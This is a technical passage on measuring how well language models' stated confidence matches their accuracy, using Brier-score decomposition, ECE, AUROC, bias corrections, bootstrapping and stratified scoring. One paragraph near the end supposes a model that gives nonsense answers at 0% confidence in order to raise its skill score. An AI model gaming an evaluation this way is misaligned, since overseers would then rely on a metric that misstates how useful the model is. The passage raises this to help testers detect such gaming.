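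The base rate is the usual reference forecast, but Siegert argues that it is often too easy to beat. The reference should be what people would use if they didn't have the forecasts being judged, and people may know more than the long-run average. In an example with European summer temperature forecasts, which used a different score with the same three terms, switching to a reference based on the previous summer reduced resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 and left reliability unchanged. For a language model, a comparable reference would be its past accuracy in each subject.

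### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed for it in past data. In the example, an overseer would read every 0.9 as 0.70 and every 0.6 as 0.45. This removes the reliability term and lowers the Brier score from 0.258 to 0.225.

Even a cruder correction works well here. The model's average confidence is 0.78 and its accuracy is 0.60, so it is overconfident by 0.18 on average. Subtracting 0.18 from every stated probability gives 0.72 and 0.42, which leaves a reliability term of only 0.0006 because almost all the miscalibration was a constant offset.

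Zhu and Ebert, in a guide for forecasters, write that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability, but not resolution. This is because a recalibration rule uses only the stated probability, so two answers with the same stated probability get the same corrected one. The rule can therefore merge groups of answers that share a stated probability, but it can't split them.

If the rule keeps the groups separate, their observed frequencies do not change, so the resolution stays the same. Merging groups with different frequencies lowers the resolution. If the rule gave both groups in the example the value 0.60, the resolution would drop from 0.015 to zero. Bröcker proved more generally that no function of a forecast has more resolution than the forecast itself. Among all such functions, the recalibrated forecast has the best expected score.

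Splitting a group requires information beyond the model's stated confidence, such as the subject of each question. Suppose that half of the 600 answers at 0.9 concern arithmetic, with 270 of 300 correct, and the other half concern history, with 150 of 300 correct. The stated 0.9 is right for arithmetic and far too high for history, but the difference is not visible in the average of 0.70. An overseer who recalibrates the two subjects separately has three groups, with frequencies of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.45. The resolution rises to 0.039 and the Brier score falls to 0.201.

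In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) call the penalty for such hidden differences the *grouping* term. In their example, half of the cases have a 90% chance of the event and the other half a 10% chance, but the forecaster always states 50%. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but failing to separate the two kinds of case adds 0.16 to the Brier score. A reliability diagram would show only a single point on the diagonal.

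Knowing the terms separately helps when comparing real forecasts. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared one-day forecasts of solar flares from four institutions for 2016 and 2017. It recalibrated each forecast with a rule under which a higher stated probability never gets a lower corrected one. The uncertainty term was 0.211.

| Source of forecast | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Score after recalibration |
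|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weather agency (NOAA) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.176 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

The Dublin forecast had the worst Brier score, although it separated days with and without flares much better than the Korean forecast and about as well as the Belgian one. Its score was poor mostly because it was miscalibrated, and recalibration would bring it to about the Belgian forecast's score. The Korean forecast was already well calibrated, so recalibration would improve its score only slightly.

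People can learn a similar correction. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. Some practised while seeing the cautious probabilities of an accurate image classifier. In a later test without the classifier, their reliability term fell from about 0.06 to 0.04. Their resolution rose by 0.010, but this was not clearly larger than the change in the groups that saw other versions of the classifier's output. They seem to have learned mainly to give less extreme numbers.

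Recalibrated confidences may cover only a narrow range. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested four recalibration methods on language models that rate texts. Two of them, Platt scaling and beta scaling, often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but they moved nearly all confidences close to the base rate. The paper describes this as a collapse of resolution. In Murphy's sense, however, recalibration loses no resolution if it gives different outputs for different inputs, although a test with wide bins may not detect the resolution that remains. If confidences hardly vary once they are well calibrated, the original ones probably did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

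All of these gains depend on new questions resembling the old ones. The score of 0.225 is also slightly optimistic, because the correction was fitted and tested on the same 1,000 answers.

### ECE and the reliability term

ECE corresponds to reliability, except that it averages the absolute gaps instead of their squares. In the example, ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) treats the two as members of one family that differ only in the power to which the gap is raised.

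With the same groups, ECE and reliability are zero in the same cases, but they can rank two miscalibrated models differently. Reliability squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, which gives large gaps more weight. Suppose Model A is overconfident by 0.10 in every group. Its ECE is 0.10 and its reliability term is 0.01. Model B is perfectly calibrated in the groups that contain 80% of its answers and overconfident by 0.40 in the rest. Its ECE is lower, at 0.08, but its reliability term is higher, at 0.032.

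Using either measure to choose between models is a more serious problem, because neither includes resolution. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) illustrates this with a model that is right half the time. One confidence estimator states 0.75 for every correct answer and 0.25 for every wrong one. It separates them completely, so recalibration would make it a perfect forecaster, yet its ECE is 0.25, while an estimator that always states 0.5 has an ECE of zero. The Brier score reverses the order, with 0.0625 for the informative estimator and 0.25 for the constant one. In practice, Ghosh and colleagues found that verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than sampling agreement but only half its resolution.

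### AUROC and resolution

AUROC and resolution both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, the correct answer is at 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.6 with probability 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385, and the two have equal confidence with probability 0.48. The AUROC is therefore 0.385 + 0.48/2 = 0.625.

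Like AUROC, resolution does not change if a formula alters the probabilities but keeps their order and merges none of them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) cites temperature scaling as one such formula, a common correction that makes all confidences more or less extreme by the same factor. Recalibrating the example to 0.70 and 0.45 therefore leaves the AUROC at 0.625 and the resolution at 0.015. In forecasts from a prediction contest, Dimitriadis and colleagues found a strong association between AUROC and their version of resolution, but only a weak one between AUROC and the Brier score.

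Still, AUROC and resolution can disagree in several ways. For example, AUROC, unlike resolution, depends on whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If the model had swapped its labels, stating 0.6 for the group that was 70% correct and 0.9 for the group that was 45% correct, its resolution would still be 0.015, but its AUROC would be 0.375, which is worse than chance. Recalibration would reverse the order of the confidences and bring the AUROC back to 0.625.

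The base rate affects resolution but not AUROC. Suppose the questions were easier and the model got 900 of 1,000 right, but it still gave 0.9 to 70% of its correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones. The AUROC would remain 0.625, but the resolution would fall from 0.015 to about 0.002, because there is little room to improve on the base rate when nearly all answers are correct.

Even on the same questions, two calibrated models can change places. Here are two that each get 600 of 1,000 answers right:

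| | Groups | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 500 answers at 0.70, 500 at 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.604 |
| Model D | 900 answers at 0.65, 100 at 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.594 |

Model D has more than twice the resolution and a slightly lower AUROC. The accuracy of its small group of doubtful answers is far from the base rate, and resolution squares that distance, whereas AUROC only counts how often a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, proved when such reversals can happen. They studied the Gini index, which ranks calibrated models in the same order as AUROC when the questions are the same. A model's *Lorenz curve* plots the cumulative share of total confidence held by its lowest-confidence answers. The Gini index and resolution must rank two models the same way if their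 Lorenz curves never cross, but may differ if the curves cross. Delong and Wüthrich recommend resolution for choosing between models, because AUROC in effect scores each model with a different loss function.

Which model is more useful depends on the decision. An overseer who accepts answers with at least 70% confidence can accept 500 from Model C and none from Model D. An overseer who has time to check only 100 answers would prefer Model D, whose doubtful group contains 85 errors. Comparing resolution alone isn't enough to choose between the models. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* points out that two sets of judgments with identical resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

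### Other proper scores

The split does not depend on squared errors. Bröcker showed that every strictly proper score has the same three parts, for any finite number of possible outcomes, and credits DeGroot and Fienberg with the result for two outcomes. Let s(p, q) be the expected score of someone who states p when the true probability is q. Two quantities follow from it:

- the *entropy* e(q) = s(q, q), the expected score of stating the true probability;
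- the *divergence* d(p, q) = s(p, q) − s(q, q), the extra penalty for stating p instead.

For a proper score, the divergence is never negative, because no other report has a better expected score than the true probability. The mean score then splits into

Σ (n_k/N) d(P_k, f_k) − Σ (n_k/N) d(ō, f_k) + e(ō),

which is again reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. For the Brier score, d(p, q) = (p − q)² and e(q) = q(1 − q), which gives Murphy's formulas.

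The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A correct answer at 0.9 costs −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and a wrong one −ln 0.1 = 2.303. Its divergence is the relative entropy (also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence),

d(p, q) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

and its resolution measures how much information, on average, the stated confidence gives about whether the answer is correct. Siegert's three sets of forecasts make the calculation easy:

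| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Issued (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.258 | 0.752 |
| Recalibrated (0.70 and 0.45) | 0.225 | 0.642 |
| Base rate (0.60) | 0.240 | 0.673 |
| Reliability | 0.033 | 0.110 |
| Resolution | 0.015 | 0.031 |
| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.673 |

Both scores rank the three sets in the same order, but the logarithmic score gives the overconfidence more weight. Its reliability term is 3.5 times its resolution, compared with 2.2 times for the Brier score, mainly because it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

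The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most when a forecast of 0 or 1 is wrong. One of the Korean solar flare forecasts gave zero probability to what then happened. This made the mean logarithmic score of the whole series infinite, so the series ranked below the Dublin forecast instead of above it. A language model that writes "100" for a wrong answer, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in Dai and Wang's tests, would also get an infinite logarithmic score, whereas the Brier penalty for each such mistake is 1.

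## Estimating the three terms from a limited sample

Murphy's formulas exactly describe a set of graded answers when each group contains a single stated probability. But a tester usually wants to know how the model will do on new questions of the same kind, and a few hundred answers may be too few to estimate that well. Grouping a wide range of probabilities together hides real differences between answers, but with only a few answers in each group, chance variation can look like miscalibration or resolution.

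### Bins that mix different probabilities

Token-level confidence can take a different value for almost every answer, so testers sort the values into bins, such as 0.8 to 1.0, and use the average stated probability in each bin as P_k. The three terms then usually fail to add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that two more terms restore the sum:

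Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + WBV − WBC

WBV = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − P_k)²

WBC = (2/N) Σ (oᵢ − f_k)(pᵢ − P_k)

Both sums run over all answers, and k is the bin that contains answer i. WBV is the variance of the stated probabilities within bins. WBC is twice their covariance with the outcomes, so it is positive when higher confidence goes with higher accuracy inside a bin. WBV and WBC are both zero if all answers in each bin have the same stated probability.

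Suppose a test consists of 100 answers that all fall in the bin from 0.8 to 1.0. The model stated 0.8 for 50 of them, of which 35 were correct, and 1.0 for the other 50, of which 45 were correct.

| | One bin | Separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.01 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Sum of the three terms | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The true Brier score is 0.16. The single bin hides the difference between 70% and 90% accuracy, so its resolution is zero, and the three terms sum to 0.17. Adding the WBV of 0.01 and subtracting the WBC of 0.02 gives 0.16.

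Stephenson and colleagues combine the two terms with resolution to get a *generalized resolution*, equal to resolution − WBV + WBC. In the example it is 0.01, the same as the resolution for separate values. But a calibration error can also appear as negative resolution. If both groups had been 90% correct, the model would have been underconfident at 0.8 and overconfident at 1.0. The bin's average confidence would still match its accuracy, so its reliability term would be zero and the generalized resolution would be −0.01.

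How much this matters depends on the bins. In seasonal forecasts of Pacific sea temperatures, Stephenson and colleagues found that the sum of the three terms exceeded the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. In *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, Siegert (2013) used ten bins for ten years of daily temperature forecasts for Dresden and got a sum of 0.0875, compared with a Brier score of 0.0868.

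Verbalized confidence rarely needs binning, because models reuse a few round numbers. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) consider it reasonable to give each value its own bin when a forecaster uses only a few values. The same approach fails for token-level confidence. If every answer has its own value, and so its own bin, the three terms still combine to give the exact Brier score, but they are useless because each observed frequency is 0 or 1. The resolution then equals the uncertainty, as it would for a perfect forecaster, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score.

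### How chance inflates the terms

If a perfectly calibrated model states probability p for n answers, the observed frequency of correct answers varies by chance around p, with variance p(1 − p)/n. This variance is also the expected squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. For 25 answers at 0.8, it is 0.8 × 0.2 / 25 = 0.0064, even though the true gap is zero. The expected absolute gap is about 0.06, so a perfectly calibrated model tested in groups like this would have an ECE of about 0.06.

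The reliability term weights each group's squared gap by n/N, so chance adds p(1 − p)/N per group, whatever the group's size. The total noise therefore grows with the number of groups and shrinks with the number of answers. For a miscalibrated model, the true accuracy replaces p, and the noise is added to the real gap's contribution.

Resolution usually grows too, because chance also moves the observed frequencies apart. Suppose a model states 20 different probabilities, 25 times each, but its answers are 80% likely to be correct whichever probability it states. Its confidence has no resolution, yet the expected estimate is 19 × 0.16 / 500, or about 0.006. If it stated two probabilities, 250 times each, the expected estimate would be about 0.0003.

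If an overseer recalibrated this model with the 20 observed frequencies, its expected Brier score on the same 500 answers would be 0.154, apparently better than the 0.160 for stating 80% throughout. On new answers, the expected score would be 0.166, because the recalibration also fits the noise in the original sample. Bröcker showed in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) that the standard decomposition is too optimistic in this way about the score that recalibration could reach.

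### Correcting the estimates

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the standard formulas overestimate reliability and underestimate uncertainty, while resolution can err in either direction. They also showed that no decomposition can be free of bias, and proposed one with less of it. In the notation used here, the correction needs two quantities:

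S = (1/N) Σ n_k f_k(1 − f_k)/(n_k − 1), over groups with at least two answers

T = ō(1 − ō)/(N − 1)

S estimates the noise from the groups, and T accounts for the tester having estimated the base rate from the same answers. The correction subtracts S from the reliability, subtracts S from the resolution and adds T to it, and adds T to the uncertainty. These changes cancel, so the total stays the same.

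The model with 600 answers at 0.9 and 400 at 0.6 had a reliability term of 0.033 and a resolution term of 0.015. Suppose a tester had found the same frequencies in only 50 answers, with 21 of 30 correct at 0.9 and 9 of 20 at 0.6.

| | Standard formulas | Corrected, 1,000 answers | Corrected, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.033 | 0.0325 | 0.023 |
| Resolution | 0.015 | 0.0148 | 0.010 |
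| Uncertainty | 0.240 | 0.2402 | 0.245 |

With 1,000 answers in two groups, the correction hardly matters. With 50, it removes almost a third of both reliability and resolution.

The corrected reliability or resolution can be negative, which is impossible for the true value. Siegert recommends reducing the correction just enough to keep all three terms within their possible ranges.

Siegert also tested the correction in 100 simulations, each with 250 forecasts and six stated values. The correction changed the average error from 0.0032 to −0.0003 for resolution (true value 0.029) and from 0.0032 to −0.0012 for reliability (true value 0.034). But the reliability estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across simulations, with or without the correction, so in a test of this size the random error is larger than the bias being removed.

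ECE has the same bias. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated outputs with the statistics of real image classifiers and found that the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of answers gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, because most confidences lay near 1 and left the lower equal-width bins nearly empty. For verbalized confidence, equal numbers may be impossible, because if half the replies are "95", they all belong in one bin.

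### Isotonic regression and smoothing

With fixed bins, the result can also depend on which bins the tester chooses. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different reliability diagrams. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* warns that this choice lets an analyst distort the results, on purpose or by accident.

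Their alternative, the CORP reliability diagram, lets the data determine the bins. It relies on *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The procedure starts with a separate group for each stated value. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency than the group below it, the two merge, until no such pair remains. Here is an example with 20 answers per value:

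| Stated probability | Correct | Observed frequency | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Siegert's three-way comparison uses the last column as the recalibrated forecasts, so the terms always add up to the Brier score and none is negative. If the observed frequencies already rise with the stated probabilities, the result is the same as Murphy's.

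CORP assumes that answers with higher stated confidence are never less likely to be correct. This assumption is plausible for most forecasters, and it prevents chance dips in accuracy from counting as resolution. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that isotonic regression gives suboptimal results when the assumption is false. In the earlier example with swapped labels, where answers at 0.6 were 70% correct and answers at 0.9 only 45%, CORP would merge the two groups and estimate a resolution of zero instead of 0.015.

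The assumption also doesn't remove the optimism Bröcker described. CORP's resolution can't be negative, so a model with uninformative confidence gets a positive estimate whenever chance produces a rising step.

Roelofs and colleagues use the same assumption to choose the number of bins for ECE. They add equal-count bins one at a time and stop before the observed frequency fails to rise from one bin to the next. They compared three recalibration methods on each of ten image classifiers. Choosing by their estimate gave the same method as a more elaborate benchmark for seven classifiers, while choosing by the usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins did so for three. For perfectly calibrated models, though, the estimate based on Ferro and Fricker's correction had less bias than theirs.

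*Smoothed calibration error* does without bins altogether. In the version by Błasiok and Nakkiran, called SmoothECE, each point t between 0 and 1 gets a weighted average of the differences between outcome and stated probability, with most of the weight on answers whose stated probability is close to t. The error adds up the absolute values:

smECE(σ) = ∫ |(1/N) Σ K_σ(t, pᵢ)(oᵢ − pᵢ)| dt, for t from 0 to 1

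K_σ is a bell curve of width σ, reflected at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the range. A wider curve never gives a larger error, so there is one width at which the error equals σ. Błasiok and Nakkiran report the error at that width, so the tester doesn't have to tune anything.

The method does not require accuracy to rise with confidence. It is stable because it treats answers with nearly equal stated probabilities as comparable. A model that is right half the time and always states 0.5 has an ECE of zero. If it instead states 0.501 for every correct answer and 0.499 for every wrong one, grouping by distinct values raises the ECE to almost 0.5, while the smoothed error stays close to zero. A small change in the smoothed error is sensible for a calibration measure, since the stated probabilities have barely moved. Like ECE, smoothed error has to be reported with a measure of resolution.

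Smooth ECE also needs its full name because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure with the same name, which smooths the outcomes instead of the differences and uses a fixed width of 0.01.

### Consistency bars and the bootstrap

A reliability diagram should show how far from the diagonal a calibrated model's points could fall by chance. Bröcker and Smith (2006) introduced *consistency bars* for this purpose in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*. A simple version keeps the stated probabilities and simulates the outcomes, marking each answer correct with the probability the model stated for it. After a thousand simulations, each group's bar covers the middle 90% of its simulated frequencies.

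For 25 answers at 0.8, the 90% bar runs from 0.68 to 0.92, and for 400 answers it runs from about 0.77 to 0.83. An observed frequency of 0.72 would not be unusual in the small group but would be strong evidence of overconfidence in the large one. A point inside its bar doesn't prove calibration, especially if the bar is long. With 20 groups, about two points should fall outside their bars even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

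Confidence bars show which true frequencies are compatible with the data. They lie around the observed frequency instead of the diagonal. An overseer needs them to judge how low the accuracy of answers given at "90%" confidence might be.

Testers usually estimate the uncertainty in the Brier score and its terms with the *bootstrap*. The tester draws N forecast-outcome pairs at random from the N in the test, with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. The tester repeats this a few thousand times, recomputing the score each time, to see how much it would vary between tests. For the Brier score itself, the middle 95% of the recomputed values can serve as its 95% confidence interval.

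The bootstrap inflates the reliability term, because each redraw adds noise to what is already in the data. For the calibrated group of 25 at 0.8, the expected squared gap is 0.0064 in the original data and about 0.0125 in the redrawn data. It is safer to take only the standard deviation from the bootstrap and center the interval on the corrected estimate. Siegert calculated standard deviations from a formula instead, and intervals extending two standard deviations on either side of the estimate contained the true value in 91 to 97 of the 100 simulated tests.

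With a small sample of answers, only large miscalibration can be detected reliably. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, miscalibration had to exceed 10 percentage points to be detected reliably with fewer than 500 answers, and detecting a miscalibration of 2 points took over 10,000 answers. They measured miscalibration as the square root of the reliability term, so 10 and 2 percentage points correspond to reliabilities of 0.01 and 0.0004.

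### Several answers to one question

All these calculations assume that the forecast-outcome pairs are independent. Tests of language models often break this assumption by sampling several answers to each question. If a model answers 200 questions ten times each, the tester has 2,000 pairs, but they may not be independent, because the model may misunderstand a question and get it wrong all ten times.

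When each question has m answers and the outcomes of any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the overall accuracy is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 8.2, so the 2,000 answers estimate accuracy about as precisely as 244 independent ones would. An ordinary bootstrap would give an interval about a third as wide as it should be. Ferro and Fricker's correction would also subtract too little when answers to the same question share a group.

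The remedy is to resample questions. The tester draws 200 questions with replacement and includes all ten answers to a question each time it is drawn. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* uses this type of bootstrap. In part of its test, the model states a probability 17 times per hypothesis as it sees more evidence, which yields 13,056 probabilities per model from only 768 episodes. The paper computes its intervals by resampling whole episodes within each of three fields of biology. It also makes sense to resample as a group any questions about the same document, or forecasts that depend on the same election.

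### A procedure for a defensible estimate

1. Divide the questions into two sets at random before looking at any results, and keep all answers to a question in the same set. Fit any recalibration on one set and compute the scores on the other.
2. Fix the groups in advance. For verbalized confidence, use the distinct values and decide how to merge rare ones. For token-level confidence or a probe, set equal-count bin edges on the first set, or commit to CORP.
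3. Compute the Brier score from the unbinned probabilities. Report it with the three corrected terms and, if the bins mix different values, the two within-bin terms.
4. For every group, give the number of answers, the number correct and the average stated probability, so that others can regroup the data. Draw consistency bars on the reliability diagram.
5. Give an interval for each score by resampling questions. To compare two models, use the same redrawn questions for both and give an interval for the difference.

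## How a model's answers differ from the weather as something to forecast

Large samples and careful intervals help only if the tester interprets the forecast-outcome pairs correctly. This is easier for rain at a single weather station, where the base rate changes slowly, every forecaster predicts the same event, and a gauge records the outcome. Tests of language models often mix question sets on which the model has very different accuracy. The event being forecast, "this answer is correct", also depends on which model gave the answer, and a person or a program has to judge whether the answer is correct.

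### Easy and hard questions in one test

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather from one day to the next, so the best possible forecast for each island is its climate. They drew daily maximum temperatures from normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and a mean of α on one island and −α on the other. The event to forecast was a temperature above zero, and each forecast came from 100 further random draws from the island's own distribution. The forecasts contained no information beyond the climate, so their skill should have been zero. But when they pooled 40,000 days from each island, the Brier skill score and a skill score based on AUROC both rose as α increased.

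The error comes from using the pooled base rate as the reference forecast. If α is 1, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, but the pooled base rate is 50%. Someone who always states each island's own frequency has a Brier score of about 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the pooled base rate, which gives an apparent skill of about 0.47.

The same thing happens with benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to test models. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions correctly on one benchmark and 10% on another of equal size, and always states its average accuracy on the benchmark as its confidence.

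| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Within either benchmark, the stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Pooling the benchmarks leaves the Brier score at 0.09 but raises the uncertainty to 0.25, because the variance of the two base rates (0.16) adds to the variance within the benchmarks (0.09). In the decomposition, that 0.16 becomes resolution. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE to expose such uninformative confidence. This works on a single benchmark, but all three measures look good on this pooled set.

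One could object that pooling only redefines the climatology, and that the scores are correct relative to the new reference. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras reply that people will draw the wrong conclusions from such scores, because the varying climate is a hidden variable that should be a predictor. For a language model, whether pooled scores mislead depends on what the overseer knows. If the overseer can't tell easy questions from hard ones, a model that can provides useful information. But an overseer who can tell a school arithmetic question from a research problem could assign the 90% and 10% without the model's help.

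The effect can be large in real data. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States with the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect yes/no forecasts and should be 0 for random ones. Pooling all locations gave 0.415, while grouping them into six climate categories and averaging the categories' scores gave about 0.28.

With language models, pooling can also change which method looks best. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested confidence signals on four sets of questions about images and sound, with accuracies from roughly 40% to over 80%. For the open model MiniCPM, the model's stated probability that its answer was right had a pooled AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.650 for a score computed from its reasoning steps. When the AUROCs for the four sets were averaged instead, the reasoning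 score was slightly ahead, at 0.660 to 0.656. The stated probability's pooled lead therefore came almost entirely from higher confidence on the easier sets. For another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, agreement among sampled answers had a pooled AUROC of 0.60, although on audio questions greater agreement went with lower accuracy.

A formula in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) explains why AUROC is so vulnerable:

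pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between groups)

Here λ is the fraction of correct–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In the two-benchmark example, λ is only 0.18, and it usually shrinks as the number of groups grows. Each group can also be a single question with several sampled answers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found that about 99% of the pairs then compare answers to different questions.

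Recalibration can make it harder to tell whether two confidence signals agree about individual answers. Ghosh and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between verbalized confidence and the probes, but it rose to 0.83 after recalibration for each combination of model and question set. They attribute the rise mostly to differences in difficulty. Recalibrating each combination separately moves both signals towards its accuracy, so the signals agree about which combinations are hard even if they still disagree about individual answers.

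### Scoring within strata

The remedy is to divide the questions into *strata*, groups with similar base rates, and to compute the scores within each stratum before averaging. If stratum s has N_s of the N answers, a Brier score of BS_s and an uncertainty of U_s, the averaged skill score is

BSS = Σ (N_s/N)(1 − BS_s/U_s)

This gives zero for the two islands and for the two benchmarks. Hamill and Juras also consider a simpler correction, which divides the pooled Brier score by the average of the strata's uncertainties. It gives zero in these examples too, but it still weights the strata unequally. They illustrate this in their slides with two places where the forecast is a 5% chance of heavy rain and none falls. The climatological chance is 5% at the first place and 25% at the second, so the skill is 0 and 0.96 respectively. The average skill is 0.48, but summing the squared errors before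 dividing gives 0.92. In the same way, a benchmark with 50% accuracy has almost 13 times the uncertainty of one with 98% accuracy and would dominate the combined score.

Averaging also has drawbacks when strata are small. The skill score in a small stratum is unstable, and if every answer is correct, it is undefined because the uncertainty is zero. A base rate computed from the same few answers also fits them too well, which makes the model's skill look lower than it is. Reporting the three terms for each stratum is then safer than relying on the average.

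The strata should be categories that an overseer could identify before seeing whether the answer is right, such as subject, language or type of task. Pooling can also hide miscalibration, since overconfidence in one domain can offset underconfidence in another. Hamill and Juras recommend checking any scoring procedure by running climatological forecasts through it and confirming that they show no skill. For a language model, this means replacing every stated confidence with its stratum's base rate.

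### Each model has its own event

Two weather services that forecast tomorrow's rain in Vienna are forecasting the same event. The uncertainty terms in their Brier scores are equal, so the service with the lower score over many days has made the better forecasts. Two language models that answer the same question are usually forecasting different events, because each model's confidence is a forecast of whether its own answer is right, and one answer can be right while the other is wrong.

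Suppose Model E gets 95% of its answers right and always states 95%. Its Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Model F gets 60% right, is also perfectly calibrated, and has a resolution of 0.05, so its Brier score is 0.24 − 0.05 = 0.19. Lower is better, and Model E's score is a quarter of Model F's, even though users can't tell from its stated confidence which answers are wrong. The skill scores are 0 for Model E and 0.21 for Model F. Many users would still prefer Model E for its higher accuracy.

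Very low accuracy also makes the Brier score look good. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested the open model Llama 3 in several languages. In Chinese, the model rarely answered correctly and had the worst ECE of any language, 0.419, but its Brier score of 0.196 was nearly the best among the languages other than English. A Brier score cannot be lower than the square of the ECE, here 0.176, so nearly all of the score came from miscalibration. It was still comparatively low because the base rate of correct answers was close to zero, which left very little uncertainty about whether an answer would be correct.

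Skill scores remove this advantage by comparing each model with its own base rate, but they have weaknesses even for weather forecasts. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, point out that a Brier skill score is no longer proper if its base rate comes from the test sample, except in the limit of a large sample. They also proved that no proper score of the usual averaged kind can give all uninformative forecasts the same expected value, so there is no unique zero point for skill. They suggest dropping the word "skill" and comparing the raw scores of different forecasting systems. This works when every system forecasts the same event, such as rain, but not for language models that each have their own event.

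Unlike a rain forecaster, a language model can also influence the event it forecasts, which is whether its answer is correct. If a model answered every question with nonsense and stated 0% confidence, it would have a perfect Brier score. Giving nonsense answers to only some questions can also improve the skill score. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly and always states 60%, so its skill is zero. If it instead answers half the questions with nonsense at 0% confidence, its accuracy falls to 30%, its Brier score to 0.12 and its uncertainty to 0.21, but its skill rises to 0.43. Testers should therefore report accuracy alongside skill.

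### Matching the items

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, tried to make comparisons fairer by controlling for accuracy. They started from a model that states the same confidence q every time and has accuracy a. If a is below q, its ECE is q − a, so ECE improves as accuracy rises even though the confidence stays the same. Across 40 comparisons of open models, they found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. They then compared the models in three ways:

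- on questions that both models got right or both got wrong (a median of 78% of the questions);
- on all questions, after weighting the more accurate model's answers so that its accuracy matched the other's;
- on a shared pool of answers from both models, with each model rating every answer.

The model with the better raw ECE stayed ahead in all three comparisons in only 28% of 120 cases. Depending on the setting, a single comparison reversed the ranking in up to 53% of cases when comparing large and small models, and up to 65% when comparing models with and without extended reasoning.

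Not all of these reversals show that the raw ranking was wrong. Suppose one model states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. If a tester reweights the first model's answers so that its accuracy falls to 60%, it appears overconfident by 30 percentage points. Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong causes a similar distortion. If the models' errors are independent, about 93% of the remaining answers are correct, and the second model appears underconfident by 33 points.

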